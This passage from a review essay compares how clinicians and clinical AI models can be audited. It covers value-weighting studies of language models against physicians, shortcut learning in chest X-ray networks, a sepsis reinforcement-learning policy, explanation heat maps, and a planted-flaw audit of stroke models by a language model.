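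Comparing shifts is a better way to judge whether doctors miss disease by testing too little. Some shifts test more patients than others, and when patients have chest pain does not depend on who is working. High-risk patients who arrive on a shift that tests a lot should therefore resemble those who arrive on one that tests little. If they fare better, the extra testing probably caught disease that the other doctors missed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that this comparison supports their findings. The comparison assumes that the shifts differ only in testing. A team that orders more tests may also watch its patients more closely, which could explain the better outcomes.

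This is a strong audit of doctors as a group, but it reveals little about any one doctor, because each sees too few untested patients who later have heart attacks. Finding an error this way also does not establish that doctors will change when told about it. The audit also depends on a model that could estimate risk for every patient, including those no doctor had tested.

### Twelve language models and 25 physicians

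Few studies directly compare models and clinicians in the same audit. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful. It concerns values, where there is often no correct answer to score against. The researchers used a language model to help write 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable choices, which physicians then edited and approved. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want treatment to continue, but several clinicians think it has become disproportionate.

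Twenty-five American physicians answered every dilemma once. Twelve language models answered each one ten times, starting afresh each time. The answers then went through a form of judgement analysis. For every choice, the researchers had recorded whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or does not affect (0) each of four values from medical ethics, which are autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Subtracting the score of one choice from that of the other gives a difference Δ for each value, and the fitted formula is

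log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

where p is the share of answers that favour the first choice. A further step converts the four weights into percentages that add up to 100.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
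| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT 5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

The bottom four models were further from the pooled physicians than 95% of individual physicians were. Gemini 3 Pro was among the closest.

The percentages exaggerate how differently the models and physicians would choose. Suppose the two choices in a dilemma differ only in that one promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, while the other does the reverse. From the percentages, the formula predicts that physicians would favour autonomy about 56% of the time and GPT 5.2 about 22%, which is still a large difference for a patient who wants to refuse treatment.

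The physicians often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two people, was 0.244, which means that two physicians chosen at random would agree on about 62% of dilemmas, compared with 50% if they answered by coin toss. The median dilemma split them roughly 18 to 7. The models' answers hardly varied from one run to the next. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the dilemmas, and its answers were no more variable on the dilemmas that divided the physicians.

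The study measured how much each model agreed with itself, but it measured only how much physicians agreed with one another, so it does not show that models are more consistent than physicians. Each of the 25 physicians might have given the same 50 answers again the next day. The value profiles of the twelve models differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did.

The physician range is also too wide. Each physician gave only 50 single answers, so some of the spread between physicians is noise, which makes it easier for a model to fall within the range. Chandak and colleagues ran another analysis that narrows the range by pooling information across physicians. In that analysis, the same four models fell outside the range with a probability above 97%, and four more did with a probability above 85%.

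A more basic weakness is that the results depend on who labels the values each choice promotes. When eight physicians relabelled the dilemmas without seeing the original labels, pairs of them agreed on 59% of labels. The researchers then replaced a label only if a majority of those who had rated it preferred another, which changed fewer than one in ten. Even so, only 2 of the 12 models kept the same full ranking of the four values, and 6 kept the same top value. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. So the study is fairly good evidence that GPT 5.2 chose differently from these physicians, but poor evidence that it ranks justice above nonmaleficence.

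The panel was a convenience sample, mostly from academic hospitals, and the model results apply only to the versions tested. In July 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its weight on autonomy was 12.0%, about twice that of GPT 5.2, and its usual answer differed on 6 of the 50 dilemmas. It fell just inside the physician range. The researchers could repeat the test in a day, whereas collecting the physicians' answers had taken from January to June.

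### An earlier comparison using altered cases

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether details that should not matter change the advice that people and models give. They altered 200 patient descriptions, for instance by swapping the patient's gender, making the patient sound unsure, or replacing a written case with a summary of a simulated conversation. They then collected answers from four models and 36 medical students on whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed tests or other resources. The models, which included GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, have all long been superseded, and the students were still in training, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

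The researchers report that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students, while changes of format affected the students more. Both findings have problems because the researchers never showed a student two versions of the same case, so that students would not recognise it. An apparent change of mind therefore reflects both the new wording and differences between students, who agreed with each other only modestly. Those differences cannot easily explain the shift in the students' average advice, however. They recommended managing at home over 30% more often when they read summaries, perhaps because the summaries had lost something important.

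For gender and style, the researchers measured stability by *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the answer to the original case helps predict the answer to the altered one. A model that always answers no when asked whether a patient should manage at home never changes its answer, but it scores zero on this measure because its first answer carries no information. The models answered no to that question almost every time, and yes almost every time to the question about resources. Their low scores may therefore reflect uniform answers as much as sensitivity to wording. Counting how often each model changed its answer would have been clearer.

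### Differences that better methods would not remove

The design of MedPerturb reflects the difficulty of testing a clinician on two versions of the same case. A model can answer the second version with no memory of the first, but a clinician remembers it. If the auditor waits for the clinician to forget, the clinician may have learned something in the meantime. Clinicians also get tired when they answer hundreds of cases in one sitting, and they may take more care than usual because they know someone is testing them.

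In other respects a clinician is easier to hold to account. A colleague can ask why a patient went home without a test, and may learn something that was never in the record, such as that a relative had promised to stay the night. Clinicians' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable, and Chandak and colleagues cite evidence that physicians' stated values diverge from their decisions. But clinicians have a professional duty to explain their decisions honestly, and can lose their licence for hiding a mistake. A model has no such duty, so any duty has to fall on its maker or the hospital.

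A model's mistakes can also affect far more patients than one doctor's. A doctor who sees 2,000 patients a year and mishandles 1% of them harms 20, whereas a model with the same failure rate would harm thousands across a large hospital group. Patients can ask another doctor for a second opinion, and doctors who disagree may catch each other's mistakes, but every patient in the group gets the same model. A hospital therefore has reason to audit a model more thoroughly than any single doctor, and it can spread the cost over many more patients.

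### A study that could settle the comparison

A fair test would give clinicians and models the same cases and measure the same things. Some cases would come in pairs that differ in one detail, which should change the decision in only half the pairs. Each clinician would answer everything twice, several weeks apart, with names and incidental facts changed and other cases mixed in to make the repeats hard to spot. The models would answer in fresh sessions. Researchers could then separate a clinician's own inconsistency from disagreement between clinicians, which neither Chandak and colleagues nor Gourabathina and colleagues could do.

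Having clinicians repeat cases is practical. Chandak's physicians needed about an hour for 50 cases, so two rounds would take about two hours. If 25 clinicians each repeated 40 cases and changed 10% of their answers, the 1,000 repeats would give the average rate of changed answers to within about two percentage points. The estimate for any one clinician would be much less precise. A clinician who changed 4 answers out of 40 could have a true rate between about 3% and 24%. Narrowing that range would take hundreds more cases, which a model could easily complete but which may be too many for a clinician.

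An auditor needs to know more than whether a clinician or a model is consistent, since either can be consistently wrong. The study should also show independent auditors half of the answers, without saying whether they came from a clinician or a model, and ask them to predict the rest. If auditors given equal numbers of answers predict models' answers more accurately than clinicians' answers, that would be good evidence for Mullainathan's view.

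The final stage would have to use real patients, because clinicians may decide differently on written cases. The model could run silently alongside the clinicians, as Epic's sepsis alarm did in Boston, while the auditors try to predict the decisions of both. Doctors would also test a random sample of the patients whom neither the clinician nor the model would have tested, to supply the results missing from *Diagnosing Physician Error*. For suspected heart attacks, they could start with a troponin test, which needs only a blood sample.

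## Whether a sound objective gives sound behaviour

An auditor of a model can start from a written objective, which no clinician can supply. Suppose the auditor finds no fault in it. The label is the right one, unlike the cost label in the care-management score, and a committee has agreed how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. The auditor may still know little about what the model does, because many different rules can meet the same objective equally well and training produces only one of them.

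### Two rules with the same score

A hypothetical program estimates the risk of pneumonia from two facts about a chest X-ray: whether it shows a shadow on the lung, and whether staff took it with a portable scanner, which they bring to patients too ill to leave the ward. Rule A uses the shadow and Rule B uses the scanner. Each rule gives a risk of either 90% or 10%.

| Patient | Shadow | Portable scanner | Pneumonia | Rule A | Rule B |
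|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| Training 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| Training 3 | No | No | No | 10% | 10% |
| Training 4 | No | No | No | 10% | 10% |
| New patient | Yes | No | Yes | 90% | 10% |

Both rules have a logarithmic loss of 0.11 on every training patient. On the new patient, Rule A's loss is again 0.11 and Rule B's is 2.30. A better loss or cost ratio could not have separated the rules, because their predictions for the training patients are identical. Testing on more patients from the same hospital would not help either if shadows and portable scanners always occur together there.

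Rule B is a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training and test data but does not rest on the disease and fails elsewhere. The number of rules that fit the data grows very quickly with the number of inputs. With k yes-or-no facts there are 2ᵏ kinds of patient. If the training data include m of those kinds, a rule can answer either way for each of the others, so the number of yes-or-no rules that fit perfectly is

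2^(2ᵏ − m)

In the table, k and m are both 2, which gives four rules. With twenty facts and 20,000 different kinds of patient in the training data, the number of rules has more than 300,000 digits. Most training methods favour simple rules. But a rule based on the scanner is as simple as one based on the shadow, and in a real image the scanner's traces may be easier to detect than a faint shadow.

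### Models that differ only by chance

Neural networks usually start training from random values, which depend on a number called the *seed*. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models repeatedly on the same data, towards the same objective, with different seeds. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do about equally well on new data from the same source.

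Ten of their models examined photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Two of the ten had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera used in training, but markedly different calibration on a fifth type not used in training. The ten models' AUCs also varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of photographs from the new camera (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. Ten models for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall, but the variation looked larger than chance would produce for only one type, and the researchers call this result exploratory.

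Another set of models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose it by measuring creatinine, and most hospital patients have this test in the morning. Patients who need closer watching often have extra tests at other hours, so a model can predict partly from when staff ordered a test. That timing partly reflects what the staff already suspect, and it may differ at another hospital with different routines.

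The researchers trained 15 of these models, with five seeds for each of three network designs. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure of accuracy. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on kidney injury, the scores fell and spread out. Two models that differed only in their seed also changed their decisions about largely different patients and moments, although an auditor who read the objective would have reached the same verdict on both.

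This stress test was artificial, and a model's use of the time may be justified because kidney function varies somewhat over the day. But the time stamps seemed unnecessary, since a model trained without them in a preliminary experiment did just as well on the ordinary test.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases from ones where the wrong rule scores best on the data. They cite a skin cancer program that relied on surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the picture did not show, so a program that ignored the ink could have scored worse. Retraining with another seed would not remove this kind of shortcut, because using it improves the objective score on those data.

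### Hospitals and markers on chest X-rays

Research on chest X-rays has measured how well a rewarded shortcut can score. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia.

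A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Networks trained on one hospital each did about as well on their own images (0.802 and 0.750), so combining the data did little to improve the detection of pneumonia within either hospital. The high combined score probably came from telling the hospitals apart. Another network, trained only to identify the hospital, was correct for 99.95% of NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

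To test the cause, the researchers assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. They changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

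The objective was the same in both rows. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are imprecise, but the rise from 0.739 to 0.899 is far too large to be due to chance.

Checking the labels carefully would have caught part of the problem. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and at Mount Sinai it counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues think this looser definition partly explains why pneumonia looked so common there. They also suggest that Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, which has nothing to do with the objective.

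During the pandemic, many teams trained programs to detect COVID-19 using positive images from one source and negative images from another, so a program could tell them apart by any difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a program and found that it lost half of its performance on images from elsewhere. They then swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative image. The marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 and the other lowered them, and both changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds. Even a program trained on positive and negative images from the same region of Spain did much worse on outside images.

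Later work has tried to find shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test whether one irrelevant feature separates the positive from the negative images. The networks detected shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. This check is useful and easy to run, but it can rule out only shortcuts based on features for which someone has built a detector.

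### A sepsis policy rewarded for survival

All these models were designed only to match a label. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018) describes a program designed to achieve what patients and doctors want, which is the patient's survival. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Komorowski and colleagues used *reinforcement learning*, in which a computer searches for the actions that bring the largest total reward. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

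If a course of treatment gives a patient a chance s of surviving, its expected reward is

100 × s − 100 × (1 − s) = 200 × s − 100

An 80% chance of survival has an expected reward of 60, and an 85% chance has an expected reward of 70. Apart from a small discount for outcomes further in the future, the policy with the highest expected reward is the one that saves the most lives. Few medical models have an aim this clear, though an auditor might object that the reward is the same for a disabled survivor as for a healthy one.

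The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible combinations every four hours. The program used intensive-care records to estimate which combination led to the best survival in each group. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses.

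Other researchers soon criticised this evaluation because no doctor had treated a patient by following the policy. The records show only what happened under the doses doctors chose, and doctors choose doses for reasons that may be missing from the record. Suppose 10% of straightforward patients and 40% of complicated ones die, whatever the dose. Doctors give the straightforward patients ordinary doses, but choose different doses when something about a patient worries them. A policy that always recommends ordinary doses will then match the doctors' choices mainly for patients who were likely to live, and will appear to save lives even though the dose makes no difference.

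Statisticians can try to correct for the difference between the policy and the doctors by giving each past patient a weight:

w = [π(a₁) / b(a₁)] × [π(a₂) / b(a₂)] × …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the doses the patient received at each step, π is the probability that the new policy would have chosen those doses, and b is the probability that the doctors would. If the policy recommends only one combination of doses at each step, a single departure from it makes π zero and removes the patient from the calculation. If doctors give the recommended combination half the time, about one patient in 1,000 will match for ten steps in a row, and ten steps cover less than two days of treatment. A hospital with 10,000 records would be judging the policy on about ten patients. The correction also fails if b doesn't account for the doctors' unrecorded reasons.

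Choosing the best of 25 combinations also favours those whose patients did well by chance. If four patients in a group received an unusual combination and all survived, it may look better than a common one with 90 survivors among 100 patients. Researchers can exclude rare combinations, but chance still affects the remaining estimates, especially those based on fewer patients.

An auditor could quickly approve the reward and still not know whether following the policy would lower mortality. Finding out would take a randomised trial, like the Swedish one in breast screening.

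### Language models and growth hormone

A general-purpose language model has no clinical objective for the auditor to approve. Yu and colleagues describe how developers first train such a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. People then write example answers for it to imitate and rank the answers it produces, and further training favours the kinds of answer they preferred. For InstructGPT, an early example, a team of about 40 contractors did this work. Nothing in this process specifies how to weigh a child's height against two years of daily injections.

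Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of the short 14-year-old boy in three separate sessions. His height was at the 10th percentile, and his growth hormone peaked at 8 ng/mL in a stimulation test, below the usual American reference value of 10 but above the 7 used in many other countries. His *bone age*, an estimate of skeletal maturity, was 15 years. As a children's hormone specialist, GPT-4 wrote to the insurer strongly recommending treatment and used the bone age to argue that time was running out. As the insurer's representative, it turned the request down and used the same bone age to argue that his growth was normal. In both letters, it claimed the support of clinical guidelines. As the boy's parents, it told him that his body was developing well without treatment.

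The instructions in this case did more than assign a role, although Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025) retells it as one in which only the frame of reference changed. They told the specialist to request approval for the treatment and the parents to discourage their son, so those two conclusions came from the person typing. Only the insurer's instruction left the decision open. The example is good evidence that GPT-4 could argue for either side from the same facts, which matters if a hospital or an insurer writes instructions that doctors and patients never see. It provides little evidence about which side GPT-4 would favour if nobody assigned it a role.

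According to Harvard Magazine, Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, took 200 pairs of simulated patients and decided for each pair whom to prioritise, defer or send to the emergency room. He then compared his choices with those of GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. All three did well on straightforward pairs but agreed with him much less when both patients had urgent needs. GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself when asked again. When Kohane gave the models sample decisions as a guide, which is one way of stating an aim, GPT-4 agreed with him more and Claude agreed with him less. The standard was a single doctor's opinion and the models are now old, but the result suggests that a clearer aim doesn't automatically improve behaviour.

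### Labels for a model's values

If nobody wrote down a model's clinical values, testers can try to measure them. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announced a proposal, led by Kohane, for labels that would tell users whether a medical program tends to favour, for instance, saving money, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. Developers would have to disclose any viewpoint they deliberately built in, such as a preference for services that earn the hospital money. Testers would find the rest by giving the program cases in which values conflict and comparing its choices with those of doctors, patients and insurers. They would need to replace the cases regularly, because published ones often end up in later models' training data.

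In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) collected pilot data for such labels. Four language models advised on two patients, one having chemotherapy and one with chest discomfort. Each case appeared once with no stated preference and then with each of twelve statements, for example that the patient preferred the safest option even if it helped less. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5. For eight of the statements, Basu had decided in advance whether the rating should go up or down.

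| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a preference | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

Every usable answer acknowledged the patient's stated preference, yet the ratings moved by only 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. A doctor who reads that a model has considered the patient's wishes therefore learns little about whether those wishes affected the advice. In a follow-up with the heart patient, Basu told GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values and explain their effect before answering, and its ratings changed slightly less than in the original test.

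A small change may not be a fault, since some patients have only one sensible treatment whatever they prefer, and a rating that starts at 2 can fall by only one point. There are also too few answers to support a real label. Each rating in the first column averages two answers, so GPT-5.2's 3.5 comes from a 4 for the heart patient and a 3 for the cancer patient. No clinician checked whether the ratings matched the advice. Basu plans a larger study with 20 to 30 cases and a panel of clinicians. Even a well-measured label would apply to only one version of a model.

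### What approving the objective settles

Better training could not have fixed the care-management score, because the fault was in its objective. If a model's objective has the right label and gives the right weight to each kind of error, an auditor who later finds a fault can rule out that cause and look at the data, the training or the way staff use the model.

The objective also provides the standard for testing behaviour. Zech and colleagues could measure how badly a network did in Indiana because they had a label to score it against. Likewise, a trial of the sepsis policy would count deaths within 90 days. Basu had no such standard and had to decide what counted as a good response to each preference. For four of the twelve statements, including a patient's wish to hear all the options, neither direction on the scale of aggressiveness was right.

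People can also add requirements to the objective. D'Amour and colleagues recommend requirements that select among models that fit equally well. For example, a kidney model's predictions might be required not to depend on the time of day. They expect such requirements to reduce accuracy only slightly when the only problem is that several rules fit the data. Other requirements may mean giving up some accuracy. Yu and colleagues describe how developers included race in the standard equation for kidney function to make it more accurate. A national task force later recommended an equation without race, to balance performance against fairness.

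Each added requirement makes the objective longer and harder to audit, and someone has to think of the requirement before it can be added. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards, and it was right every time. They had to look through the images themselves to notice that the emergency department used a different make of scanner, whose images were archived with black and white reversed.

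## What explanations and queries reveal about a model

Zech and colleagues noticed the reversed X-rays only because they looked through the images themselves. Explanation methods should make such discoveries depend less on luck, by showing an auditor which parts of an image, or which facts about a patient, affect a model's output. An auditor can also submit invented patients and watch how the output changes. This takes only *query access*, the ability to submit cases and see outputs without seeing the model's inner workings. Researchers have tried both approaches on models they had deliberately given faults, so they knew what an auditor ought to find.

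### How a heat map is made

Most explanations of a single prediction are *feature attributions*, which give each input a score for how much it contributed. The inputs of an image model are dots, so software can display the scores as a heat map over the picture. The simplest score is the *gradient*:

attribution of input i = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

Here S is the model's output and xᵢ is the brightness of dot i. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that dot gets very slightly brighter. Given a neural network's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a computer can calculate the gradients for all the dots in a single pass back through the network.

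A gradient can miss an important input. Imagine a sepsis score that adds one point for each unit of lactate, a blood marker of severe illness, between 1 and 4, and nothing beyond that. For a patient with a lactate of 6, a slight change makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, although lactate accounts for three points of the score. *Integrated gradients* deal with this by moving from a baseline value to the patient's value and averaging the gradient along the way:

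attribution = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂x] dα

where x̄ is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path. From a baseline of 1, the gradient is 1 for the first 60% of the path and 0 after that. The attribution is (6 − 1) × 0.6, which gives the three points.

SHAP, a popular method for tabular data, approximates the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose fever alone adds 1 point to a patient's score, low blood pressure alone adds 2, and the two together add 5. Fever contributes 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so it gets 2. Low blood pressure gets the average of 2 and 4, which is 3. Another model might always add 2 for fever and 3 for low blood pressure. SHAP would give the same explanation for both models when a patient has both symptoms, but the models would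 score a patient with fever alone differently. An auditor who has an explanation of one patient's score therefore still has to check how the model scores other patients.

### Whether heat maps expose known faults

A heat map that explains a model should change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, until nothing the networks had learned remained. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from Grad-CAM, a coarser method that works from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, produced almost the same picture throughout. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without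 a trained model.

After the researchers randomised several of the model's layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against "bird", were scrambled almost as soon as the randomisation began. Someone judging the map by eye could easily have missed this.

Developers still use this check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image model and found that the heat maps changed substantially after randomisation, as they should. Passing the check shows that a map depends on the model, but a person may still be unable to use the map to find a fault.

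Two further studies tested that directly. In the first, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, and the heat maps highlighted the background. The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Most who saw heat maps from a model with a similar fault noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but their median willingness to recommend the model was still 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on the type of map. Participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

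In the second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays of hands and knees after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every training image of one class, such as children before puberty. They confirmed each fault with queries, counting a model as faulty if adding the tag to untagged images switched more than 85% of its predictions to the tagged class.

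On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty model's heat maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 (1 means identical) to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Maps from a clean model, which ignored the tag, had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the same ideal. Because the maps tend to highlight the tag whether or not the model uses it, an auditor who trusted them would raise many false alarms. On untagged images the maps gave no reliable warning, and none of the methods dealt well with the blur.

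The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers. They warned some participants about possible faults of this kind. The table gives the median answers, where 5 means "definitely".

| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Clean model, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
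| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how far a prediction depends on something the auditor names, such as stripes. Only the people who had both these scores and a warning rejected the faulty model. The paper calls the methods ineffective for unknown faults. This is slightly harsher than its figures support, since people with a heat map doubted the faulty model more than people without one, but a rating of 3 would not stop a sale. The results may underestimate what a specialist could do with a visible fault, because a radiologist would know that a hospital tag has nothing to do with the age of a bone, though a specialist would have no such advantage with a slight blur.

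*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) compared several explanation methods on a model with a known false association and found a smoothed form of integrated gradients the most promising. Even so, a heat map is most useful for raising suspicions that an auditor can then test by changing the image. DeGrave and colleagues ran such a test, which didn't require interpreting a heat map, by swapping the left-right markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

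### A blinded test on stroke models

In a *planted-flaw test*, researchers put known faults into a model to see whether an auditor finds them. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran such a test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the auditor.

Liu and Yang took the records of a trial that enrolled 19,435 stroke patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. They trained models to predict death within six months, or death or dependency at six months, from 25 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. For each outcome they built a logistic regression, an additive model with pairwise terms, a set of boosted trees and a neural network. These eight clean models ranked later patients about equally well, with C statistics of about 0.79. Liu and Yang then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in every copy,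 which gave 24 flawed models.

| Flaw | Change to the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated group | Log odds lowered by 1 for patients with two or three given features | Women who have lost half their field of vision |
| Reversed risk factor | Effect of an established risk factor turned into its opposite | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk of death |
| Implausible step | Log odds raised or lowered by 1 above a cut-off | Predicted risk jumps above the age of 69 |

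Lowering the log odds by 1 turns a 50% risk into 27%, so these were serious faults. To reverse a risk factor, the researchers added

δ(x) = −2 × (f(x) − f(x_ref))

to the model's output f(x), where x_ref is the same patient without the risk factor. If drowsiness had raised a patient's log odds by 0.8, this subtracts 1.6, and drowsiness now lowers them by 0.8.

Astra could write code and run it in a tool that returned the log odds for any patients it made up. It could not see the weights, the training data or any patient's outcome. The researchers fixed the rules for judging its answers before the first run. Afterwards, they checked all 1,219 pieces of code Astra had run under these conditions and found no attempt to look inside the models. Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, typically in 16 minutes.

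#### Finding a flaw by queries

An implausible step is easy to find with queries. The auditor submits the same patient at every age from 40 to 95 and looks for a jump. An underestimated group takes a comparison of four versions of one patient:

f(both features) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

If a model only adds the effects of its inputs, this comes to zero. If it underestimates women with a visual field loss by 1, the result is −1. Twenty-five inputs form 300 pairs and 2,300 sets of three, which a computer can work through quickly.

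Testing a model on invented patients is far more efficient than waiting for suitable real ones, because the auditor can invent as many as needed. However, the same 25 inputs form more than three million sets of ten, so a fault that appears only when ten particular facts coincide would be much harder to find than the ones Liu and Yang planted.

#### What the auditor found

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence consists of 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest reversal, in a risk factor that changed the clean model's log odds by only 0.29 on average.

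A short program written for the purpose found all 24. The comparison favours the program, which was designed around the three kinds of flaw and given a list of established risk factors, while Astra had to supply those factors from its own knowledge. But Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, though they did not say that any had been planted. A hospital that knows which faults it fears can therefore write a program instead of using a language model. A language model would be more valuable for finding faults that nobody had thought of, but this test did not include any.

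Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. On later patients, the formulas reproduced the models' log odds with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.959 for formulas fitted by an analyst. The typical formula had 128 terms and the analyst's had 42, so Rudin's complaint that people end up with two models to understand applies here. Doctors won't read a formula that long, though a program can check it against the model.

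#### False alarms

The runs produced 1,132 reports of problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them. A report of a step or an underestimated group passed if the model's average behaviour showed an effect of at least 0.25 in the reported direction. Sixty percent of the reports failed the check, whereas Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

Most of the 655 failed reports described something real in the model. When the researchers looked again, they found that 412 described something smaller than the limit, usually a small step, and 79 described something true of at least 5% of patients. They could not find what the other 164 described, and these made up 15% of all the reports that could be checked. The researchers chose these categories after seeing the results, so the breakdown is less reliable than the 60% failure rate.

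When a model had a planted flaw, Astra nearly always listed it first. This is of limited help to an auditor, who doesn't know in advance whether a model has one. In 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, Astra listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those the first problem it listed was not in the model.

If a regulator had 100 models, 10 of them with a serious flaw of these kinds, and investigated the first problem on every list, it would follow up about 9 of these flaws and 79 other reports. Running the preset check first would cut the 79 to about 23, a few of which might be worth correcting anyway. The check takes very little effort because it needs only more queries.

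#### Unexpected relationships

Liu and Yang also asked for relationships in the models that a doctor would not expect, in case a model had learned something new about stroke. Astra extracted 601 such relationships from the clean models. The researchers then tested them in patients who had joined the trial after the training patients. They counted a relationship as holding if it had the stated direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

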